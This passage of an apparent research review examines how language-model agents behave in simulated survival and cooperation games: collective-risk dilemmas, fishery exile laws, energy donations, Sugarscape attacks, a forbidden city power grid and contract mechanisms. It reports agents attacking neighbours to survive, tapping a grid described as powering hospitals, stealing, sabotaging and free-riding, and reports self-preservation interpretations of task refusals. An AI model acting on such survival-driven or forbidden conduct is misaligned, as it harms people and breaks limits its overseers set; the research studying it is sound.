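| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Four models paid about the fair share of 20 at every positive risk, whether or not the target was worth reaching. Caution might explain the payments at low risk, since a cautious player may prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Four of the five models also paid at zero risk, which neither caution nor kindness explains, because a payment there costs the player money and helps nobody else. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk. It paid the same amount at 10% risk as at 90%, so it responded to whether there was a threat but not to how large it was.

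Qwen3-235B missed the target in 108 of its 110 games. It usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, even when failure meant certain ruin. All 110 groups would have succeeded if every player had contributed the same amount in the tenth round as in the ninth. The model skipped its last contribution equally often whether the group needed it or could reach the target without it, so this was not calculated free-riding. Grok 4.20 groups reached the target of 120 around the seventh round, but each player then contributed another 13 units on average, with no benefit.

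GPT-5.6 Luna's failures look more strategic. If the pool holds 108 units before the last round, all six players must contribute 2 units to reach the target, and Luna almost always did. If it holds 110, five contributions are enough, so any one player can skip theirs if the other five contribute. Luna skipped its contribution about half the time in such cases. Luna's groups that were ahead of schedule before the last round therefore reached the target in only 27% of games, compared with 92% for those exactly on schedule.

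### Habit, instructions and arithmetic

The standard prompt called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target and twice hinted at an equal split. Huynh and colleagues tested whether this language produced the payments. When they replaced the moral and dramatic words with neutral ones, most models still paid at zero risk. Removing the hints did not reduce any model's average payment, and Qwen3-235B's nearly doubled.

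Telling the agents that only their own final payoff mattered had a much larger effect. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell to 0.3 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's to 1.4, though Grok 4.20 still paid 36.7. GPT-5.6 Luna also began to respond to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%, the clearest case in the study of a model behaving as the theory of the game predicts. The other models did not match the theory. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk but the full share at 10%.

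Misunderstanding the game does not explain most of the flat response. In separate calls, the researchers asked one player which strategy would leave it with more on average: paying 2 units every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. Their answers switched from paying nothing at low risk to paying at high risk. Yet the same players paid an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen3-235B wrongly answered that paying nothing was better at every risk level, but still paid.

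The question was easier than the game because it told the model whether the group would reach the target, whereas an agent in the game has to guess what the others will do. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model knew its best move during the game and ignored it. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a question may prompt the model to calculate, while a request for a move prompts a habitual response, but their data can't confirm this.

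### Playing with others

To remove guesswork about partners, Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted players. In some games, the scripted players always contributed nothing, which put the target out of reach. In others, they always contributed the maximum and reached the target without the model's help. The best response in both cases is to contribute nothing, but no model did so in any of the 500 games.

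A model that doesn't know its partners follow a script might reasonably contribute for a few rounds while it learns how they behave, but later contributions are harder to justify. Once the outcome could no longer change, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely stopped contributing, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 wasted between 8 and 16 more units per game. Some of this waste may have come from arithmetic errors, because the prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total.

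Most of the models adapted to the other players. Across partners who always paid nothing, the fair share or the maximum, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments for every model except Grok 4.20. The risk of losing everything explained at most 5%, including its effects in combination with the partner type. It would have explained 50% for a player that always made the best response.

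Mixing models revealed a weakness that did not show in self-play. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time by paying exactly the required amount. When one Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen skipped the last payment. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to pay slightly more than necessary, never failed with the same partner. Generous partners also encouraged free-riding. GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units when grouped with five copies of Grok 4.20.

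The researchers then used these results to simulate agents that kept copying whichever model earned more. When one Qwen3-235B plays with five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 90% risk, it can expect to keep 9.5 units and each of the others 9.2. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would have kept 20 each, so replacing one with Qwen3-235B leaves all six players with less, but Qwen3-235B still keeps the most. In a population of only six agents, copying the top earner therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, and the group's success rate at 90% risk was 47%, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

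With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite won at 50% and 90% risk. Copies of Qwen3-235B now often met each other and failed, while copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite met each other and did well. The winner depends on which models take part and how strongly agents favour higher earners, so the ranking is weak evidence about these models in general. But a developer who runs one group and keeps its highest earner may be selecting the agent that harms the group most, even though every member faces the same threat.

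### Why success in self-play proves little

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in all ten games at 90% risk, but it also succeeded in all ten at zero risk, so the 90% results alone don't show that it responded to the threat. An agent that weighs the risk and an agent that always contributes an equal share behave identically whenever an equal share is the right choice. They are even harder to tell apart when all the players are copies of the same model, because the agent never meets a partner with a different habit.

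Huynh and colleagues therefore argue that evaluations should vary the incentives and the partners, and measure what agents contribute when contributing is pointless. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models in six economic games, including a collective-risk game with a fixed 50% chance of loss. Their results can show which models contribute more, but a test at one level of risk can't show whether the threat is the reason, however many models it includes.

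Kumar and colleagues tested models in a game where the weakest member limits everyone's payoff. They found that models that made more effort in the game also wrote more accurate scientific reports when they worked in teams, even after controlling for general ability and other factors. If cooperative habits do carry over to real work, choosing a model that has them may help a group more than threatening a model that lacks them.

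### Did the rule, a habit or the wording do the work?

Chen found large changes in behaviour after altering one clause, while Huynh and colleagues found almost none after raising a risk from 10% to 90%. These results are compatible because Chen's clauses change who is in danger and how soon, so an agent can work out whom to fear or sacrifice, while Huynh and colleagues change only a number in the prompt. Their game also has an obvious default of 2 units per player per round, whereas agents with 1, 5 and 6 units have no such default.

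Both studies tested the same version of Claude Haiku 4.5. It lost almost no agents under Chen's all-or-nothing rule, but in the collective-risk dilemma, eight of its ten groups reached the target without any threat. A habit of paying a fair share could therefore explain both results. However, Chen's prompt told the agents to become the richest, and this model stopped paying at zero risk when its instructions were openly selfish, so the threat of a shared death may have influenced the agents in Chen's games. Nobody has tested this by running those games without the final penalty.

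Other experiments show that wording can change these choices more than the stakes do. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to imagine a vote among all living people. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if about half or more of the voters choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the prompt stated plainly that choosing A means survival. They chose B in 68.8% of trials when the prompt described the same rules by their effects on the group, including that everyone survives if most people choose B.

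Wang and Zhang call B the cooperative choice, which is debatable because everyone would also survive if everyone chose A. Only B exposes the voter to a risk of death, and a change of phrasing was enough to make most models choose it. The models answered a single hypothetical question about people, so the result may not apply to agents that play a long game and risk their own shutdown.

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same amount leaves the best strategy unchanged, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that doing so changed how much models cooperated, by amounts that depended on the model and the language of the prompt. If a designer raises a penalty from 10 points to 1,000 and the models cooperate more, they may be reacting to the size of the number itself.

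Group labels can also influence agents without changing their payoffs. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 9 to 25 agents a common task, such as electing a leader, in which all succeeded or failed together. When the agents could see which model family each of them belonged to, they split into factions along those lines, and the success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The factions disappeared without labels, but they followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them so that they were false, or replaced them with colours.

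Unlike the sentence that Chen removed, these labels contained no information about who stood to lose. The agents risked only failing a task in these games, so a threat of elimination might have united the factions. Still, a shared outcome was not enough to make the agents ignore labels that had no effect on it.

### Testing a rule before using it

Because the safest rule differed between models, Chen proposes that developers certify a rule separately for each deployment. The developer first measures how unequal the agents' resources are, how much of the group's total resources the target requires, and whether any agent could meet the target alone. The developer then describes how many agents would bear the loss under the candidate rule, whether the rule identifies who they will be, and whether they are likely to be rich or poor.

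The developer next runs trials with the models it intends to use. These measure how often the whole group collapses, how often agents sacrifice a member they could have saved, and how many agents survive. The developer sets acceptable limits for each measure and rejects any rule that exceeds them. Approval applies only to the tested conditions, so a new model version, prompt, rule or division of resources requires new trials. After deployment, the developer monitors whether the same kind of agent keeps being eliminated. If the victim's identity is meant to be secret, the developer also checks whether the agents have worked it out.

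Chen offers this as a template and has not yet tried it on a working system. Many things could invalidate an approval, including secret communication between agents and differences between the trials and real use.

The results of Huynh and colleagues suggest adding two tests. The first is to try mixed groups wherever a deployment might contain different models, since replacing a single agent made a group that had never failed usually fail. The second is to repeat the trials without the penalty. Without that comparison, a developer could approve a shared-death rule because the agents cooperate under it, and accept the risk of losing them all at once, when they would have cooperated anyway.

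## What do agents do when each can die separately in a shared world?

Under a shared-death rule, agents either all survive or all die. In many simulated worlds, agents instead draw on a common supply but can die separately, so one can survive a shortage that kills another.

Much of the research on such worlds builds on GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In it, language-model agents harvest a common resource, such as a fishery, which regrows if they leave enough behind. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents could discuss limiting their harvests but could not enforce any agreement.

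### Laws for a shrinking fishery

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave the agents that power in a version called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents fish in one lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, so the group needs 35. An agent that catches too few can draw on its savings, but once those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good.

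Rehm tested three levels of scarcity. With a capacity of 100, the lake can supply 50 fish every round. At the middle level, capacity is 65 and the sustainable catch is 32.5, so all five agents can live only if they save some of the early surplus. At the harshest level, capacity is 56 and the sustainable catch is 28, which feeds exactly four. If five agents take 35 fish a round at this level, they leave 21 in the first round, which double to 42. In the second round they leave 7, which double to 14, too few to feed all five in the third.

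In half of these games, any agent could propose a law after the fishing and talking, written as a short Python program. The simulation ran the program on a copy of the world, showed the agents what it would change, and put it to a majority vote. A law that passed ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings in or out of a common treasury, or remove a member. Eight models each played five runs, so each percentage in the table is out of 40 runs.

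| State of the lake | Survival without starvation, no laws | Survival without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Enough only with careful saving | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Enough for four | 0.0% | 2.5% |

A run counts as a success if the group reaches round 12 and nobody starves. Exile does not count as starvation, so a group could succeed with a single member left.

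When fish were plentiful, laws raised the number of successful runs from 21 to 30. Four of the nine extra successes came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed every time without laws. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time in a single test, but Rehm ran six such tests, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%. The benefit is therefore plausible but not well established. Laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

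A treasury helped more. Rehm gave some groups at the harshest level 100 units to start with, which they could distribute only by passing a law. Once the lake has shrunk, five agents fall 7 fish short each round, so 100 units would cover the gap for fourteen rounds, longer than the whole game. Successes rose from 1 to 11 in 40 runs, and in ten of those 11 all five agents survived. Exile laws fell from 23% to 6% of proposals. But all the successes came from three of the eight models, even though groups of the other five had the same treasury.

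Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting also produced 11 successes, but all 11 involved shrinking the group. A designer who compared only success rates would think the two remedies were equivalent.

### Voting on who must go

Without a treasury, the agents often proposed exile but almost never agreed to it. Across all three levels of scarcity, 35% of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6% of proposed laws that the preview showed would remove an agent.

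At the harshest level, 91 of the 118 laws whose previews showed a removal would have removed two or more agents, although a well-managed lake could feed four. Agents that would have been removed voted yes 6% of the time, and agents that would have stayed voted yes only 18% of the time. One of the 91 passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it, and it removed four of the five agents, including its author. Three of those four voted for it. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Of the 40 groups at that level that voted on their laws without a treasury or extra reasoning, this group was the only one to reach round 12 without starvation.

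Authors usually wrote exile laws without naming anyone, and learned from the preview whom the law would exile. Authors without extra reasoning voted for their own law 66% of the time when it would exile only others, but 19% of the time when it would exile the author.

To find out what moved the votes, Rehm took a conservation law that one group had passed and put edited versions of it to individual agents. If the law removed an agent at once and the ballot named that agent, 8% approved. If the removal waited until the lake fell to 10 fish, so that the ballot showed no victim, 55% approved. A follow-up varied the delay and the name separately:

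| | Removal happens at once | Removal waits for a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot does not name the agent | 15% | 55% |
| Ballot names the agent | 9% | 33% |

Delay made more difference than anonymity. Naming the agent to be removed cut approval of a delayed removal by 39 percentage points when the voter was the one named, and by about 6 points when a peer was. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes on the delayed law, and a large gap remained when Rehm showed them the full code, so they had not simply overlooked it.

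Rehm concludes that what these groups enact depends more on the form of a choice than on their ethical beliefs. But the delay also changes the likely consequences, because the delayed law removes nobody unless the lake nearly empties. In the live games, a removal followed 24 of the 66 delayed exile laws that groups passed, compared with 28 of the 31 exile laws that showed a victim. An agent that weighs likely consequences therefore has good reason to accept the delayed law more readily.

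Such a law may also come too late to help, since 10 fish can feed only one agent. In the live games at the harshest level, all seven groups that first removed a member in rounds 1 to 3 avoided starvation, compared with only one of the six that first removed one in round 6 or later. The samples are small, and groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

Removing the vote was not enough either. When one agent could enact laws alone, every exile law took effect, but only 6 of 40 groups succeeded. Single rulers also passed slightly fewer laws than voting groups, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of voting.

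### Volunteering to leave

Rehm asked the same eight models to vote on a simpler law that immediately removes a single named agent. Each model saw only a description of the situation, with no game before or after it. The models approved their own removal 4% of the time when the lake could feed everyone and 34% of the time when it could feed only four.

Adding a note about duty to the community at the top of the prompt raised that 34% to 91%, while a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The notes are two different short paragraphs, although Rehm's abstract attributes the swing to a single sentence of framing. The first describes sacrifice for the group as a virtue that communal survival will reward. The second tells the agent to put its own survival above any claim about the greater good. The models largely followed the notes, and Rehm treats the effect of the first as an upper limit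 on what framing can do. The 34% is probably the better guide to what these models do when nobody tells them what to value, at least on this ballot.

Averaged over all levels of scarcity, the duty note made models 36 points more willing to remove themselves but only 6 points more willing to remove a peer. The self-interest note made them 13 points more willing to remove a peer.

Telling voters that the removed peer would soon die lowered approval by 10 points, while telling them that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning lowered it by 28. The law on the ballot met none of the procedural conditions, so a model that voted against it may just have been following the rules it had been given. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that these models care more about procedure than about death. Whichever note voters saw, more than 90% of responses reported an ethical concern,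 including most of those that approved the removal.

### Paying to think and paying to rescue

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made rescue possible by letting a donation from another agent revive one that has run out of energy. The agents pay for every token, a word or piece of a word, that they generate. The cost of a response is

0.015 × number of tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters).

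A model with 4 billion parameters uses 120 units of energy to write 4,000 tokens, and one with 9 billion uses 180. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solve the same question split the reward. A wrong answer earns nothing. An agent whose energy reaches zero is deactivated. Donating energy takes up the donor's turn, so the donor also loses a chance to earn more.

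All the agents' instructions stressed staying active. In one version each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, and in the other it was to maximise the total energy of all the agents. Each version ran five times, for 30 rounds each time.

| Model | Rounds active, own energy | Rounds active, total energy | Runs with a deactivation, own energy | Runs with a deactivation, total energy | Turns spent donating, total energy |
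|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0% |

No agent donated when the goal was its own energy. With the shared goal, the smaller models repeatedly revived the two larger ones, and two of the smaller models sometimes ran out of energy themselves. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a willingness to risk deactivation for the group.

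The group gained little from the donations. Its agents were active for a combined 109 rounds with the selfish goal and 112 with the shared one, out of a possible 150. The donations mostly moved activity from efficient agents to inefficient ones. When working for themselves, the two larger models had earned only 0.55 and 0.38 units for each unit they spent, so energy given to them was likely to shrink. A group trying to maximise its total energy would have done better to leave them inactive. The agents could see one another's recent results, but they may not have calculated this, or they may have valued rescue for its own sake.

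It is also unclear whether the donors chose to die. Deactivation was reversible, so a donor may have hoped to be rescued in turn, or it may have misjudged how much it could spare. The donors' shared goal also came only from a prompt, and they had no training on group results. When the researchers made models of every size use the same amount of energy per token, no agent ran out of energy and none donated. The agents evidently donated to revive others and had no general habit of evening out wealth.

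Talking also used tokens, since each round began with the agents recommending actions to one another. Without this step, and with the shared goal, Qwen3-8B stayed active in every round of all five runs. But the agents chose the same question much more often, about 21 times per run compared with 9, and so had to split more rewards.

In a separate test, the agents could pay 10 units to make a question worthless to whoever attempted it. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in total and only with the selfish goal. Sabotage used up a turn that the agent could have spent earning. Agents with the selfish goal also more often recommended the same question to several others while avoiding it themselves, a subtler form of self-interest that required them to give up less.

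These results come from five small models, each in one seat, and five runs of each version. The 40% deactivation rate for Gemma4-E4B means it was deactivated in two of the five runs. Model size is also hard to separate from other differences between the models, so the findings are better treated as hypotheses than as facts about large models or agents in general.

### Attacks, abandoned tasks and a forbidden power supply

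*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* places agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of simple creatures foraging on a grid. Agents use energy to move, and die when they run out. An agent can share energy with a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules without setting a goal.

In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that wins an attack can survive longer, but it will still die unless food arrives from outside. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. One agent announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about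 six trials per model. With so few trials, the exact rates mean little, though the variation between models is harder to dismiss.

In another test, a lone agent was told to fetch treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed poison and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon kill the agent, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

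The paper interprets the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But the models that always entered the poison made only about half as much progress north as they did on the safe path, probably because the poison killed them on the way. An agent that expects to die before reaching the treasure has little reason to set out, even if it cares only about the treasure. A better test would let the agent finish the task and die afterwards.

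Agents under survival pressure can also harm people outside the group. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) puts four copies of a model in a world where each loses one unit of power per turn for 13 turns. They can draw from a shared battery or tap a city grid that gives 10 units at a time. According to the prompt, the grid powers hospitals and homes, tapping it harms people and is forbidden, and the agent's primary goal is survival.

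In the scarce version, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to survive. The battery holds 10, so all four survive if each takes 2.5. In the other two versions, each agent starts with 15 or 30 units, so none needs the battery.

Behaviour differed sharply among the 11 models. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, even when power was scarce. Groups of Qwen-2.5-72B tapped it an average of 31 times per run when power was scarce and about 20 times when every agent began with more than twice the power it needed. Mohammadi and Yavari emphasise that scarcity made this model behave worse, but survival pressure can't explain the 20 taps, which needlessly took roughly 200 units of power from the city. Six of the 11 models did not use the grid significantly more or less when power was scarce.

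The agents hardly ever gave one another power. Models that left the grid alone often failed to divide the battery properly, and only about half of their agents survived in the scarce version. Helping was awkward because donor and recipient both had to spend turns travelling to the same room. The prompt also warned against long negotiations. A lack of concern for others is therefore only one possible explanation.

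### How much of this is role-play?

A language model that reads about falling energy and a neighbour it can kill may attack because such stories usually go that way. When the researchers added one sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. With the same sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time.

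*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* takes the drop in GPT-4o's attacks after it was told it was playing as a sign that its original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. Role-play explains the result at least as well. The added sentence changed the kind of text the model was continuing, but not the energy rules or the consequences of dying, so an agent protecting its place in that world had the same reason to attack as before.

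Mohammadi and Yavari found a similar sensitivity when they gave agents simulated emotions. After an agent tapped the grid, they told it in its next prompt that it felt guilty and wanted to put things right. After it helped others, they told it that it felt satisfied. In the scarce version, this reduced the average number of taps by Qwen-2.5-72B groups from 31 to 7. Putting similar statements in the original instructions reduced it only to about 21.

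None of these deaths had any consequence for the model outside the simulation. Even if the behaviour was role-play, it could be harmful, because an agent with access to real equipment could do real damage while acting out a story about survival. But in that case, rewriting the prompt might prevent more harm than adjusting the rewards and penalties.

### When one agent gains from another's death

Eliminating agents by rank can set them against each other, just as scarcity can. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated world where six agents in two teams gather materials for building projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns, the simulation removes the surviving agent that has contributed least, so four of the six die even if everyone works perfectly.

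Suppose one agent has contributed 8 units and a teammate 9. If the first agent is carrying 2 units, it can deposit them before the cut and lead 10 to 9. If it is carrying nothing, it can get the same result by stealing 2 units that the teammate was about to deposit and handing them in as its own. Either move could save it, but the theft adds nothing to what the team would have had anyway. The researchers argue that ranking makes it rational to harm competitors, but that isn't true of every attack. If the second-lowest contributor kills the lowest, it becomes the lowest itself and is next to be eliminated.

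The agents, all copies of GPT-OSS-120B, rarely acted on this incentive. When ordered to sabotage opponents, they attacked or stole in a third of their actions. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, they never did. Under rules written by Claude Opus 4.5, which allowed harm when survival demanded it, 0.6% of their actions were attacks or thefts. Every group had rules of conduct, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of ranking alone.

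The researchers had a language model repeatedly revise the agents' rules. Under the resulting rules, the agents deposited materials immediately and stopped sending most of their messages. The groups completed 91% of their projects, compared with 30% when they were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, but exactly two agents survived in both cases.

Under a shared-death rule, by contrast, all agents survive or die together, so none can survive by letting the others fail. Chen's games combined the threats of separate and shared death, and agents sometimes let the poorest member die because they expected to outlive it.

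In the fishery, the agents come into conflict because there are too few fish for all of them to survive. Five agents sharing 28 fish get 5.6 each, but each needs 7, so exiling one leaves just enough for the other four. When fish are plentiful or the treasury is full, exile no longer has this benefit, even though each agent can still die separately.

If the designer instead made all five agents die whenever one left or starved, none could gain by exiling a neighbour, and all would have a strong reason to save early and share what they had. But if the lake could still feed only four and there were no reserves, this rule would kill four agents that could otherwise have lived.

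## When do an agent's own future payoffs keep it cooperative?

A selfish agent that will meet the same partner again has more to lose than one playing a single round, because it can also lose payoffs from later rounds. This may be enough to make it cooperate.

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for an agent that defects on a cooperator, who gets 0. Each agent cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If δ is the discount factor, an agent that keeps cooperating expects

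3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Now suppose that a single defection kills both agents at the end of the round. The defector gets its 5 and nothing afterwards, so cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4.

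The threat of death therefore works on slightly less patient agents. The difference is small because the grim trigger already takes away 2 of a defector's 3 points in every later round, and death takes away only the remaining 1. An agent that also dislikes dying in itself, apart from the lost points, needs even less patience. If this dislike lowers its payoff from dying by one more point, the bound falls to 0.25.

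Neither threat removes the bad equilibrium, in which both agents always defect. If an agent's partner always defects, defecting is still the better reply. Under the fatal rule, the partner's defection kills both agents whatever the agent does, and defecting at least earns it a point first.

### What accidents cost

Suppose each of two agents defects by accident in 1% of rounds. The chance that neither does so in a given round is 0.99², or about 98%, so under the fatal rule the pair has about a 2% chance of dying each round and lasts about 50 rounds on average. A group of ten would last about ten rounds on average.

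The table compares the fatal rule with two milder responses. The middle column gives the lowest discount factor at which cooperation is worthwhile if there are no accidents. The last column gives an agent's expected total payoff at a discount factor of 0.99 if accidents happen 1% of the time, except during a punishment, when none happen. Without accidents, the total would be 300 in every row.

| What follows a defection | Discount factor needed | Expected total with accidents |
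|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of mutual defection, then a fresh start | 0.62 | 291 |
| Mutual defection for good | 0.50 | 167 |
| Both agents die | 0.40 | 101 |

The harshest response deters the most impatient agents, but it also wastes the most. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter patient agents, so a fatal rule only makes their accidents more harmful.

### Why a known last round undoes the argument

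If both agents know that round ten is the last, neither has any future payoff to lose by defecting in it. Both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so cooperating in round nine earns no later reward. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every round before it.

A fatal rule doesn't prevent this. In round nine, an agent that cooperates gets 3 points and survives to get 1 more in round ten, while an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5 immediately. A designer can fix the rule by making survival past the last round worth at least 2 points. Cooperating in round ten then yields at least 5, which is no worse than defecting for 5 and dying, and agents have a reason to cooperate in earlier rounds too.

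The designer can also keep the agents from knowing which round is the last. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, the game lasts five rounds on average, and an agent that doesn't otherwise discount the future behaves as if δ were 0.8. If the agent also discounts each later round by a factor of 0.6, its effective δ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is just too low for the grim trigger to work.

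In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and three-player contribution games. They report that the models defected more near the end, whereas perfectly calculating agents would have defected from the start. Because every game had ten rounds, the experiment can't show whether the models were responding to the approaching end or would have cooperated less over time anyway.

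### Patience can sustain bad arrangements too

The folk theorem is, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting, so mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that patient agents can sustain.

Suppose agent A cooperates in every round while agent B alternates between cooperating and defecting, and both defect permanently if either departs from this pattern. A averages 1.5 per round and B averages 4. A prefers being exploited half the time to getting 1 per round from mutual defection, so the arrangement is an equilibrium at any discount factor above about 0.84. Similarly, two sellers can keep prices high by threatening each other with a price war.

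The rule that kills both agents after any defection would make A and B's arrangement impossible, because B's first defection would end the game. The rule therefore protects an agent from this kind of exploitation, but it also prevents agents from forgiving a mistake.

### Replacing patience with a mediator or a contract

Repetition is only one way to give agents an incentive to cooperate. *CoopEval* compares it with reputation, mediation and contracts. With reputation, agents meet a new partner each round but can see what that partner did before. Mediation and contracts can work without future rounds.

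A mediator is a third party that can act on an agent's behalf. In *CoopEval*, each agent first proposes a mediator by stating which move the mediator will make if one agent delegates to it and which if both do. The agents then vote for as many proposals as they like, and the proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Finally, each agent either makes its own move or delegates to the winning mediator.

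A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating too. If it defects instead, the mediator also defects and both agents get 1. If the other agent doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting, so delegating is never the worse choice. A mediator that always cooperates would be useless, because an agent could defect against one that had delegated and get 5.

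A contract changes the payoffs directly. Each agent proposes a payment for every possible move, the agents vote, and the winning contract takes effect only if everyone signs it. Suppose it requires a defector to pay the other agent 3 points. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, where neither agent pays. If the other agent defects, cooperating yields 3, while defecting yields 1 because the two payments cancel out. Any payment above 2 makes cooperating the better move in both cases.

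Unlike repetition, these solutions require that the agents can trust the mediator to follow its stated plan, and that somebody observes the moves and enforces the payments. A real marketplace would have to build these conditions, which *CoopEval* provides as part of its setup.

### What happened when language models used them

*CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Stronger models have since replaced most of these. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points. Across four social dilemmas, the study ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

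Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played a public goods game in which three players each decide whether to contribute one unit. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower one, but the cheaper seller gains 2 points and the other loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides whether to share the proceeds.

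The table shows the results on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, with records of past partners | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
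| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated with any regularity. Contracts worked best on average, partly because the whole group needed only one good proposal and the remaining decision was easy. GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available, which lowered the mediation scores.

Models can gain unequally even when the average payoff is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen3 averaged 1.78. These figures are noisy, but they suggest that a model may sign or honour agreements that mainly benefit others.

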